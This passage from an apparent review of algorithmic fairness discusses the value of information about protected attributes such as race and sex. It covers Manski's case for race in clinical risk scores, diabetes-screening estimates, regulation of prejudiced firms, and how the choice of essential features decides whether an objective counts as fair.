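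Suppose the college in the noisy-grades example has equally many applicants from each group and sees only their ranks within their group. It then does best to admit the top 6.0 per cent of each group, and its expected payoff falls by about 5 per cent. This policy moves places between the groups and makes their admission rates equal, but the grades are as noisy as before, so the college is no better at recognising the ablest applicants in the second group. An applicant with an ability of 2 has a 42 per cent chance of admission in the first group and 31 per cent in the second.

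Hiding the attribute may also benefit a group nobody meant to protect. Strack and Yang consider a seller who sets different prices for different customers but must offer the same range of prices to two equally large groups. If no customer values the product at more than twice what any other does, the seller does best to rank each group's customers by valuation, pair those of equal rank, and charge both the lower of their two valuations. If one group values the product more at every rank, its members keep the difference between their valuation and the price while the other group gains nothing, even though laws against price discrimination usually aim to help people who can afford less.

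Keeping a protected attribute completely secret can waste information, and one alternative is to let a signal reveal a little about it. *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a solution for complete secrecy by He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz. Suppose a statistics office knows which of an employment agency's jobseekers would still be out of work in a year and so need coaching. They make up 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men. The office can label 30 per cent of each sex "yes", all of whom need coaching, and 60 per cent of each sex "no", none of whom do. The remaining 10 per cent of each sex are labelled "mixed", which covers men who need coaching and women who don't. The agency learns the exact outcome for nine people in ten and nothing about anyone's sex.

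Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead allow each label to be up to a fixed number of times as common in one group as in another. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, they find a signal within this limit that is best for every decision-maker. For some common objectives, letting a label be about 2.7 times as common in one group as in the other can double the value of the signal compared with complete secrecy. But a "mixed" label, or its equivalent, then gives some evidence of a person's sex.

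### The limit on any fairness intervention

Blackwell's results also show how much a better algorithm could achieve without better data. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish *aleatoric* discrimination, which comes from the data, from *epistemic* discrimination, which comes from choices made in building the model. Aleatoric discrimination would remain even if a developer had unlimited records and computing power. The authors measure it by the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on the given features while meeting a fairness constraint. They measure epistemic discrimination by the gap between this limit and a real model's accuracy.

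A simple example is the lender with perfect scores for one group and uninformative scores for the other. If the groups are equally large, the lender can predict repayment correctly for everyone in the first group and half of the second, an accuracy of 75 per cent. In the second group, people who will repay and people who will default look identical, so the lender must approve them at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires it to do the same in the first group, ignoring its perfect scores. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent, and no algorithm that satisfies the constraint can do better. If the lender had perfect scores for both groups, accuracy would be 100 per cent with or without the constraint.

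Real features are neither perfect nor useless, so finding the limit is harder. Wang, Gao and colleagues treat a person's group and true outcome together as the state and the features as a signal about it. Any classifier's prediction is then a garbling of the features, so by Blackwell's theorem its error rates in each group must satisfy a long list of inequalities. Their algorithm finds the error rates that give the highest accuracy while meeting the fairness constraint and any inequalities already added. It then adds the inequality these rates violate most and repeats. Each round can only lower the estimated limit, which stays above the true limit as long as the data give accurate probabilities. When they left out Blackwell's conditions, the estimate was close to 100 per cent accuracy however strict the constraint, so it would have been no use to a developer.

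They compared five existing fairness methods with this limit, using equalized odds as the constraint. The best methods came very close to it on two standard datasets, one for predicting income and the other for predicting reoffending. They conclude that new methods of this kind could improve little on these results for such data. The experiments trained and tested each model on the same full dataset, which removes errors from small samples, so a model in use could fall further below the limit. The limit is also calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, even if they are as prejudiced as the hospital's performance scores.

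Wang, Gao and colleagues then deliberately made the information unequal. They erased 10 per cent of the entries for men in the income data and for white defendants in the reoffending data, and 10, 50 or 70 per cent of the entries for women and Black defendants, filling each gap with the most common value. As the data on women and Black defendants got worse, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy of a leading fairness method. The method could still reduce the difference between the groups, but only by making much less accurate predictions overall.

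## The case for using the attribute where it helps

Collecting better data about a group takes time and money, but a doctor often already knows a patient's race and can use it to predict illness. If the prediction leads to better treatment, a doctor who ignores race makes the patient worse off. People who make this argument see a positive value of information as a reason to use the protected attribute, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues see it as a sign that the objective may be unfair.

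### Manski's argument for including race

In the early 2020s several American medical bodies recommended removing race from formulas that predict disease. The economist Charles Manski argues against this in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022). He assumes that the doctor wants whatever is best for the patients, can treat one patient without affecting another, and knows the true probability of illness for each combination of race and the characteristics already used, such as age and blood pressure. The best plan is then to group patients by their characteristics and give each group the care with the highest average benefit. Free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, so grouping by race as well as the other characteristics never makes the average result worse, and it improves that result if the best care for patients who share those other characteristics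 differs by race.

Each racial group also gets the care that is best for it on average, so no group loses when the doctor considers race. Manski's conclusion that ignoring race "would harm patients of all races" is a little stronger than the argument supports, because a group loses only if ignoring race changes its treatment.

Two of the four objections Manski answers are that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that nobody has shown that race causes the illness. Manski replies that prediction needs only a statistical association. For example, doctors using the US National Cancer Institute's breast cancer calculator consider cancer in a woman's mother, sisters and daughters without knowing how much of the association comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings.

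Critics also say that formulas that include race worsen racial inequities in health. Manski replies that a doctor treats patients fairly by doing the best for each of them, given what the doctor can observe. The last objection is that many patients find the use of race offensive. Manski calls their fear understandable, given America's racial history, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to give up more accurate predictions because of it.

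The reply about association is sound, but it doesn't settle whether doctors should rely on race when they could measure whatever race stands in for. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes a critic, Briggs, who accepts the mathematics but objects that race is a proxy for many other variables, often more likely to be social or economic than biological. Manski had already suggested that data on patients' DNA and surroundings might one day make race unnecessary. Research on lung function gives this some support. In British data, *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that adding race to a model that included height cut the average error for Black people by 47 per cent, but by only 25 per cent once the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status.

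The reply about inequity depends on accurate probabilities. The American Heart Association's risk score for patients in hospital with heart failure gives Black patients a lower risk of death because they died less often in the data behind it. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may be because the Black patients in the data had unusually good access to care. Hospitals are more likely to admit people to cardiology if they have already seen a cardiologist, and there are racial disparities in who has. A hospital with poorer patients could therefore underestimate the risk to its Black patients by using this score.

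### What race adds to diabetes screening

Manski's argument doesn't quantify how much patients gain. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, estimated the gain for one decision. They used data on about 18,000 people from a national American health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. The people were surveyed between 2011 and 2018, were aged 18 to 70, were not pregnant, and had a body mass index (BMI) between 18.5 and 50. One model predicted each person's risk of diabetes from age and BMI, and a second also used race and ethnicity.

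The model without race was badly miscalibrated, underestimating the risk of diabetes for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimating it for White people. Among Asian people with a predicted risk of 1 per cent, about 2 per cent had diabetes. Among White people with a predicted risk of 2 per cent, slightly under 1.5 per cent did. Adding race largely removed the miscalibration, while adding ten other facts, including family history, income and waist size, did not.

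To value the improvement, Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening one person at 1 unit and the benefit of detecting a case at 70 units. Screening someone whose probability of diabetes is *p* then has an expected payoff of 70*p* − 1, so the cut-off is 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.5 per cent in medical guidelines. They put the cost of screening, including the test and burdens such as time off work, at $100. On these assumptions, using race is worth an average of $1.50 per person. In the table below, the last column divides each group's gain by the share of its members whose recommendation changes.

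| Group | Same recommendation with or without race | Gain per person | Approximate gain per changed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 | $48 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | $23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | $1 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | $1 |

The gains are small partly because most people's risk is far enough from the cut-off that both models give the same recommendation. Someone with a 10 per cent risk gains $600 from screening, but both models recommend it. The recommendation changes only for people close to the cut-off, where screening is worth about as much as it costs. An Asian person with a predicted risk of 1 per cent and a true risk of 2 per cent loses only $40 by missing the test.

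These two effects multiply. Suppose a model understates the risk of everyone in a group by a small amount *d*. Let *f* be the density of predicted risks near the cut-off, so that a band of width *d* contains a share *fd* of the group. That share misses screening by mistake. Their true risks are above the cut-off by between 0 and *d*, or *d*/2 on average, so each of them loses an average of 70*d*/2. The loss per member of the group is

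$$fd \times \frac{70\,d}{2} \;=\; 35\,f d^2$$

Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, so a model can be visibly wrong about a group and still cause its members little loss.

### Later studies and scarce treatments

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, applied the same approach to three other diseases. They started with models that include race and that doctors already use. To remove race, they averaged each person's predicted risk over the racial groups, weighted by how common each group is among people who share that person's other characteristics. The net benefits below are per 10,000 people, and one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it.

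| Decision | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race | Extra net benefit from race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Including race increases the benefit of these models by about 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. These estimates assume the original models are accurate. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that they were pointing out statistical errors on both sides. Some people deny that a social category can improve predictions, while others assume that because all information has value, race must be worth including.

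Many decisions can change with little effect on measured utility. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a calculator for urinary infections in young children, one that used race and a later one that replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. The two versions gave different recommendations about whether to take a urine sample by catheter for 77 of the 292 children in the test data, but average expected utility fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about health because the paper calculated utility from medical bills. It counted a missed infection as the cost of a second hospital visit and some antibiotics, and added nothing for the child's suffering or lasting harm.

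Using race can help much more when treatment is scarce. If only the half of Americans at highest risk could be screened for diabetes, the risk cut-off would be about 6 per cent. Someone at that cut-off gains $320 from screening, so changing the recommendation has a large effect on them. Coots and colleagues estimate that the benefit of using race would then be about ten times larger for racial minorities. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could get statins, the benefit of using race would be about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients.

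But if the number of places is fixed, giving one to a patient denies it to somebody else. Manski's assumption that treating one patient doesn't affect the others then fails, and the guarantee that no group loses no longer holds.

### Society's objective and the designer's

Manski's doctor wants what is best for the patient, but an employer or lender may have other aims. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore separate society's objective from the system designer's and ask what each implies about access to the protected attribute.

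The model has a planner who acts for society and fills a limited number of places, such as jobs in a government agency. The planner adds up the outcomes of the people selected, such as their output at work, with each outcome multiplied by a weight *ψ* for the person's group. Let *θ* be a person's expected outcome given everything the planner knows, including their group. The planner selects people in order of *ψθ*, highest first, until the places run out. Suppose *ψ* is 1.25 for a disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, and the last person selected has a *ψθ* of 0.5. The cut-off for *θ* is then 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for everyone else.

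The planner's concern for equality affects only these cut-offs. It is no reason to withhold *S* or any other useful information from the model that predicts *θ*, because the planner still wants to find the most promising people within each group. Rambachan and colleagues show that this holds even if the records are biased. If performance reviews understate the output of disadvantaged workers, the planner still trains the model on the reviews and then corrects its predictions. The planner would ignore the reviews only if they contained no information about output. But to make the correction, the planner must judge how large the bias is, and it cannot learn that from the reviews.

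The answer changes when private firms build the systems and some of them are prejudiced against the disadvantaged group. The regulator doesn't know which firms are prejudiced and can only restrict the information that firms use. In this part of the model, Rambachan and colleagues assume that a person's group doesn't help predict output once a firm knows the other relevant characteristics. Banning the use of group then doesn't make unprejudiced firms worse off, and it stops prejudiced firms from using group directly.

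Prejudiced firms can still use proxies. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and a firm multiplies the expected output of advantaged workers by 1.2 and of disadvantaged workers by 0.8. A certain hobby has no bearing on output, but 80 per cent of advantaged applicants and 20 per cent of disadvantaged ones mention it. Among applicants with an expected output of 0.5, the firm values those who mention the hobby at 0.56 and the rest at 0.44. The regulator could ban the use of hobbies, but a hobby might be a sign of skill at another firm. Each detail the regulator lets firms use can improve the predictions of unprejudiced firms and give prejudiced firms another proxy.

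Audits solve this problem in the model. If firms have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict output at each firm. It can then permit those characteristics and ban all others, including group membership. Prejudiced firms end up making the same choices as unprejudiced firms with the same data and number of places. Disclosing the decision rule alone is not enough, because the regulator still can't tell why a firm uses the hobby.

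The planner's case for using *S* therefore does not extend to private firms. But the case for banning *S* relies on the assumption that it adds nothing to the other data, which was false for diabetes. Rambachan and colleagues do not work out what a regulator should do when a private firm might be prejudiced and *S* would also improve its predictions.

### Bans, stigma and trust

A law may forbid using a protected attribute even where using it would benefit the people it describes. One defence of such a law is that courts and regulators often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, so a simple ban may prevent more harm than it causes. Rambachan and colleagues found that, when their model did not include algorithms, the best rules resembled American anti-discrimination policy at the time, which restricted both the direct use of group membership and practices with unequal effects. This defence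 is weaker when the decision-maker acts for the people concerned, as a doctor should, or when outsiders can inspect the whole system.

Other objections concern harms that the calculations leave out. Using race may encourage people to think of racial differences as biological, add to stigma, or make patients trust doctors less. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the doctor LaShyra Nolen describes having to guess or ask a patient's race at the end of an appointment because a heart disease calculator required it. Nolen also criticises an old kidney function formula whose race adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed their access to transplants.

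Coots and colleagues argue that the race-adjusted kidney formula was largely accurate for Black patients. They say that hospitals that dropped the adjustment made these patients look sicker than they probably were, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. A revised formula replaces race with the level of a blood protein, cystatin C, and is approximately calibrated for both groups.

American heart disease guidelines also moved to equations without race in March 2026. According to Undark, the new equations use kidney health, diabetes and postcode. Such replacements may not work for every population. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* keeps race in its model because removing it would understate the risk of an average Black patient by about 3 percentage points. But the three-year rate of heart attacks and similar events among Black patients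 in that study was 36 per cent, and at risks this high a difference of 3 points may not change anyone's treatment.

Where the gain from using race is small, modest distress or loss of trust can outweigh it. On the diabetes figures, harm valued at more than $1.50 per person would be enough. But Asian Americans would lose $7.70 each if doctors stopped using race, much more than the average. A clinic could reduce the intrusion by asking about race only when the answer could change its recommendation, so it wouldn't ask anyone whose risk is far from the cut-off.

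Manski points out that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities. Surveys could help answer this. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, asked people about a similar trade-off in a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. They estimated that if the programme spent $50,000 a year in Santa Clara County, California, to maximise attendance, it would provide $6.86 per White client but only $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse. Their survey measured how many court appearances people would give up for more equal spending. Their method then builds these preferences into the objective and searches for the policy that best satisfies them.

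### Who gains from the information

The objective in the diabetes study represents the patient's interests, so the patient gains from the information. Suppose an insurer makes similar predictions to decide whom to cover. It charges everyone $150 and pays $10,000 to anyone who develops diabetes. Two applicants have the same age and BMI, but the Asian applicant has a 2 per cent risk and the White applicant a 0.8 per cent risk. An insurer that doesn't know their race expects to pay an average of $140 and covers both, for a profit of $10 each. An insurer that knows their race covers only the White applicant, for a profit of $70. Knowing their race is therefore worth an average of $25 per applicant to the insurer, but the Asian applicant loses the chance of cover.

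Manski's argument supports using race for the screening decision but not for the insurance decision, because only the doctor's objective represents the person being judged. By contrast, if having diabetes is an essential feature, both objectives are VoI-fair. The doctor's use of race to estimate the patient's risk is then like using an applicant's group to correct biased grades. The insurer's objective is VoI-fair because its payoff depends only on whether the applicant develops diabetes and whether the insurer covers them. A critic could object to it on grounds of VoI-fairness only by arguing that diabetes is not a legitimate reason to refuse cover.

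The two views can also conflict over helping a disadvantaged group. If the planner's cut-off is 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for everyone else, the planner selects someone with an expected outcome of 0.45 only if they belong to the disadvantaged group. If the expected outcome is the only essential feature, knowing the person's group still has value, so the planner's objective is not VoI-fair. The objective of a prejudiced employer who gives the extra weight to the advantaged group is not VoI-fair either. Rambachan and colleagues treat the planner's weights as society's preferences and the employer's as a reason for regulation. Someone who accepts VoI-fairness could defend the planner by arguing that disadvantage makes group membership a legitimate basis for the decision, in which case the test would not apply.

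## Which other information the attribute is compared with

In the diabetes example, knowing an applicant's race is valuable to an insurer that already knows the applicant's age and BMI. It would add nothing if the insurer also knew whether the applicant will develop diabetes, so the insurer's objective is VoI-fair if diabetes is an essential feature. The same objective can pass one test and fail the other because Manski compares race with what the doctor can see, while Jørgensen and colleagues compare it with whatever would be a legitimate basis for the decision.

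### Proxies and complements

The employment agency from earlier pays 0.35 to coach a jobseeker. Among people with the same file, 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men need coaching, and *S* is worth 0.025 per person. Suppose the file also lists a hobby that is correlated with the person's sex but otherwise provides no information about the outcome.

| How often the hobby matches the person's sex | Value of the hobby | Extra value of *S* once the agency knows the hobby |
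|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0.025 | 0 |

When the hobby matches *S* perfectly, *S* adds nothing, but the agency still coaches the men and not the women. A test that compared *S* with the whole file would therefore pass an objective that rewards treating the sexes differently. Deleting one variable at a time would not reveal the problem either, because the agency can use whichever of *S* and the hobby remains. It loses the 0.025 only if both are deleted.

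Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals *substitutes* if the value each one adds never rises as the decision-maker learns more of the others, and *complements* if it never falls. For example, let *X* and *S* be separate tosses of a fair coin, and let *Y* be 1 exactly when they differ. Someone who sees only one toss still thinks *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while someone who sees both knows *Y*. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculate that under squared error each toss is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1/4. *S* therefore adds nothing for someone who hasn't seen *X*, and 1/4 for someone who has.

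*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a decision with the same structure. A company shows a job advertisement for software engineers only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of each sex has strong skills, men and women see the advertisement equally often, and the discrimination appears only when men and women with the same level of skill are compared.

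Because of complements, accepting more grounds for a decision can turn a pass into a failure under VoI-fairness. In the coin example, an objective that rewards predicting *Y* passes if nothing is essential but fails if *X* is essential. Dutta and colleagues measure a different quantity, the disparity in a model's output that its accepted features cannot explain, and they require that it never rise when someone accepts another feature. VoI-fairness doesn't meet the equivalent requirement. That is defensible, because a person who knows *X* has a reason to want *S*.

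Whether signals are substitutes or complements also depends on the objective. In another of Chen and Waggoner's examples, the decision-maker has to predict two unrelated yes-or-no facts. In the agency's case, either the file or *S* alone would completely reveal the first fact, but revealing the second would require both. If a correct answer earns 2 points for the first fact and 1 point for the second, *S* adds 1 point without the file and 0.5 with it. If the points are reversed, *S* adds 0.5 without the file and 1 with it.

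### How simpler rules create an incentive

*S* can also gain value when a decision-maker leaves out features that matter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays to simplify its ranking. If applicants from a disadvantaged group write strong essays less often because their schools had fewer resources, the college now gains from knowing an applicant's group, which helps predict the quality of the essay it no longer reads.

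Their model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and a college that wants to admit the most productive applicants. It makes three assumptions:

- Productivity depends only on an applicant's features, so group makes no difference among people whose features are all the same.
- The more productive a combination of features is, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged group.
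- Different sets of applicants never have the same average productivity by coincidence.

A simplified rule puts applicants into cells, scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average productivity, and admits people from the highest-scoring cell down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that if such a rule ignores group and puts people of different productivity in the same cell, then for some number of places, splitting the cells by group raises the average productivity of those admitted and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places. Splitting never has the opposite effect on either measure, whatever the number of places. A college that used every feature would gain nothing from knowing the group.

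The paper's small symbolic example is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose an applicant with both a degree and experience produces 1, and anyone else produces almost nothing. The two groups are the same size. In the advantaged group, 90 per cent have a degree and 80 per cent have experience. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. Within each group, people with one qualification are no more likely to have the other.

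Suppose the college sees only degrees and has places for 45 per cent of applicants. Graduates have an average productivity of 0.74, but the average is 0.8 for advantaged graduates and 0.2 for disadvantaged ones. A college that ignores group picks at random among the graduates, and a tenth of the people it admits are disadvantaged. A college that uses group admits all the advantaged graduates and nobody else, which raises the average productivity of those admitted from 0.74 to 0.8. It rejects even the disadvantaged graduates who have experience and are as productive as anyone, because it cannot see their experience.

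Group can be more useful than a feature that affects productivity. In another example, an applicant is productive if they have at least two of three qualifications. Suppose 90 per cent of the advantaged group and 10 per cent of the disadvantaged group have each qualification. If a college has places for half its applicants and can check only one fact about each, 91 per cent of the people it admits are productive when it checks a qualification, and 97 per cent when it checks group.

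Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that something similar happened when some American localities stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks widened afterward. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see a criminal record relied more on race.

The incentive doesn't always work against the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a numerical example that breaks the second assumption, although the advantaged group is still more productive on average. With the same two qualifications as labels, it looks like this:

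| Degree | Experience | Productivity | Advantaged, share of all applicants | Disadvantaged, share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 4% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 6% | 2% |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 6% | 7% |
| No | No | 0.02 | 34% | 35% |

Average productivity is higher in the advantaged group (0.182) than in the disadvantaged group (0.174). But the disadvantaged group has the higher average among both graduates (0.825 against 0.72) and non-graduates (0.05 against 0.047). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses within each subgroup. A college that otherwise sees only degrees still gains from knowing the group, but it now uses the information in the disadvantaged group's favour.

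In all of these examples, the college's objective is VoI-fair if the full list of features is essential, because productivity depends on nothing else. The incentive to use group comes entirely from what the college can't see or has chosen to ignore, so changing the objective would be an odd remedy. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main theorem supports looking at more features instead. Any rule that is simple in their sense, such as a short decision tree, can be replaced by a more complicated one that does at least as well on both average productivity and the disadvantaged group's share of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places. In the case with 90 and 80 per cent, the college could start by admitting the disadvantaged applicants who have both qualifications.

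### One objective, two verdicts

Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation of admissions to a mathematics department shows how much the result depends on which other information the attribute is compared with. The repaired objective described earlier as a way to avoid Pareto domination comes from the same simulation. About a third of the 100,000 applicants are from a minority, and the department admits exactly half of all applicants. It wants as many graduates as possible, and about 30 per cent of applicants would graduate if admitted. It sees each applicant's group, mathematics test score and résumé score.

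Minority applicants have lower scores on average, especially for their résumés. But among applicants with the same test and résumé scores, those from the minority are more likely to graduate. This is because a hidden trait raises both scores and the chance of graduating, and a minority applicant needs more of it to reach the same scores. Among applicants with the same test score but possibly different résumé scores, those from the minority are less likely to graduate, because their résumés are probably weaker and résumés also help predict graduation.

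If graduation is the essential feature, the objective passes because it counts only graduates. The department then favours minority applicants over others with the same two scores, which Jørgensen and colleagues don't consider unfair. But the objective would also pass if the department had no résumés, and the department would then set a higher test cut-off for the minority. Jørgensen and colleagues think people may find that unfair, so they suggest treating the test score as essential instead. The objective then fails, because a department that knew only test scores would gain from also knowing each applicant's group. The 7-percentage-point adjustment mentioned earlier fixes this by deducting 0.070 graduates for each majority applicant the department admits.

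| | Original objective | Repaired objective |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority applicants admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The places that move to minority applicants lead to 394 degrees, compared with 491 if they had stayed with majority applicants. Over 100 repetitions of the simulation, the department lost an average of 76 graduates and admitted an average of 2,089 more minority applicants.

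A third choice is to treat both scores as essential features. The original objective fails again, but this time because knowing the group would help minority applicants, so a repair of the same kind would have to give the bonus to the majority. The department in the simulation sees both scores, so even before the repair it favoured minority applicants over others with the same scores. The deduction of 0.070 adds to that advantage, although its size is based on an imaginary department that sees only the test score.

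### Hiring by hair length

The choice of *F* has an even larger effect on the employer who needs strong workers but can see only their hair. Suppose there are as many men as women, and strength averages 1 among men and −1 among women, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Shorter hair gets a higher score, and hair scores have the same averages and standard deviations as strength. Within each sex, hair and strength are independent. The payoff from hiring someone is their strength.

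If strength is essential, the best policy is to hire everyone whose hair score is above 0. This policy hires 84 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women, whatever their strength. If nothing is essential, the closest VoI-fair objective rewards strength minus the average for the person's sex, so hair has no value. The recommendation changes from guessing strength to making the same decision for everyone, such as hiring everyone or nobody.

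Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that people who reject the hair policy think strength is inessential. To test this, suppose the employer can measure strength directly and also knows each applicant's sex. If nothing is essential, it should hire men whose strength is above 1 and women whose strength is above −1. Few people would want a fire service to hire this way. Firefighters may have to carry people out of burning buildings, and Dutta and colleagues use their weightlifting ability as an example of a feature that an employer may need even if it leads to disparity. Someone who agrees with them considers strength essential for that job, so if they reject the hair policy, they must be objecting to the poor evidence.

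The list of essential features can reasonably differ between jobs. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) makes this point about its own version of the choice, noting that physical strength might be a legitimate influence when the job is physical. But the list shouldn't change just because an employer has lost its strength tests and has only photographs left.

### Does the choice of *F* decide the answer?

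A critic could say that choosing *F* already settles the moral question and that the calculation only makes the answer look rigorous. This is largely right, because an employer can guarantee a pass by declaring everything it rewards essential, and the mathematics cannot show that the employer is wrong.

The calculation is still useful after people have agreed on *F*. Few people would have guessed from the test scores alone that the admissions objective favours the majority if résumés are missing and the minority if they are available. The calculation also gives the size of the repair. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' work, each committee member has a preference for how much weight to give diversity, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues derive the 0.070 from the data and the choice of the test score. Judgement still matters a great deal, because choosing graduation would have made the repair zero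 and choosing both scores would have changed its sign. But people can argue more easily about whether to count a résumé than about whether to prefer 0.070 to 0.050.

Jørgensen and colleagues reply, correctly, that other fairness frameworks need a similar judgement. Dutta and colleagues assume that the user knows which features are critical, and acknowledge that identifying them may take domain knowledge and ethical evaluation. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) divides the influence of a protected attribute into direct, indirect and spurious effects, and the user has to decide which of them count as a business necessity. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a choice between weak and strong necessity. Both require group differences in a score to match those in the real outcome, but strong necessity places no limit on the extra differences that can appear when the decision-maker turns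 the score into a yes or a no.

The reply shows only that the problem is common, which doesn't make it harmless. Demographic parity and equalized odds have it too. Neither requires a list, but each has a fixed answer built in, so anyone who chooses one makes the judgement without having to state it. Under demographic parity, nothing justifies different selection rates, while under equalized odds the recorded outcome can justify them, along with any prejudice in the record.

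A mistake about *F* may also do more harm under VoI-fairness than under some of the alternatives. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* lets an effect accepted as necessary influence predictions only as much as it influences the real outcome. VoI-fairness sets no such limit, so once strength is accepted as essential, an employer can pass with an objective that rewards strength far more than the job requires.

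### Settling a dispute over *F*

The law already settles some cases. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains that American law on disparate impact may allow an employer to use a feature that is relevant to the business even if it correlates with a protected attribute. Dutta and colleagues add that the US Equal Pay Act permits pay differences between men and women if merit or seniority explains them. An employer and its critics can therefore start from a list of permitted information that neither of them wrote.

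Evidence can remove a feature from that list. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court rejected aptitude tests as well as the diploma requirement because they were not related to the job. But a feature may not stay on the list even if it predicts performance. Dutta and colleagues describe an employer whose coding tests and reference letters both help to identify good employees. They would let the employer use the tests even if the tests create a disparity, but use the letters only if the letters don't add to it.

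What belongs in *F* also depends on how well the test measures ability. In the admissions simulation, minority applicants score 0.6 lower on the test, on average, than majority applicants with the same hidden trait. At a real college, such a gap could come from a flaw in the test or from a real difference in mathematical preparation. If the test is flawed, mathematical ability belongs in *F* but the score does not, as with the college that has biased grades. To investigate, the college could check whether students from the two groups with the same test score do equally well in its first mathematics course.

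*Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends discussing the variables and their roles before considering a fairness metric. For VoI-fairness, that would mean writing down *F* and the reasons for it before anyone knows which applicants would gain, which can make a dispute over *F* more honest. An auditor could then check VoI-fairness under every version of *F* that someone seriously defends. If they all led to the same verdict and the same kind of repair, nobody would need to resolve the disagreement. In the admissions case they don't, but the exercise would still narrow the dispute to whether graduation, the test and the résumé are legitimate grounds for admission.

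Jørgensen and colleagues allow people to revise the list *F* after seeing an unacceptable policy. This is reasonable if people must also apply the revised list to similar decisions, as in the check with direct measurements of strength.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose the résumé score is accurate and predicts graduation, but minority applicants score lower because fewer of them could afford unpaid work experience. More data could show how large this effect is, but not whether the college may reject applicants because of it. The college, a regulator or a court would have to decide that and give its reasons.

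## Testing an objective that is only approximately known

Even when people agree on which features are essential, the objective they test may differ slightly from the one they care about. The employment agency, for example, can only estimate what coaching costs relative to its benefit, so its true cut-off might be 0.33 or 0.41 instead of 0.35. Whether the test's result still holds depends on the size of the error and on whether the test found that *S* has value.

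### How far an error can move the value

Suppose the payoffs under the written objective *U* and the true objective *U*′ never differ by more than *e*, whatever the decision and the state. The expected payoff of any policy then differs by at most *e* between the two. The best attainable expected payoff also differs by at most *e*, because the best policy under one objective loses at most *e* when we judge it by the other. The value of *S* is the difference between two such maxima, and each can move by *e*, possibly in opposite directions, so

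$$\big|\,\text{value of } S \text{ under } U' \;-\; \text{value of } S \text{ under } U\,\big| \;\le\; 2e$$

If the measured value is above 2*e*, the true objective must therefore also reward using *S*. At a cut-off of 0.35, *S* is worth 0.025 per jobseeker. If the agency's payoffs are wrong by at most 0.01, *S* is worth at least 0.005 under the true objective.

The worst case can nearly happen. Suppose 90 per cent of the people with a given file are women, the expected gain from coaching a woman is zero, and coaching a man loses 0.30. *S* then has no value. If the true payoff is 0.01 higher for coaching a woman and 0.01 lower for leaving her out, *S* is worth 0.018. When the two groups are equally large and the decision is yes or no, the value can change by at most *e*, so the agency in the original example can be sure that *S* is worth at least 0.015.

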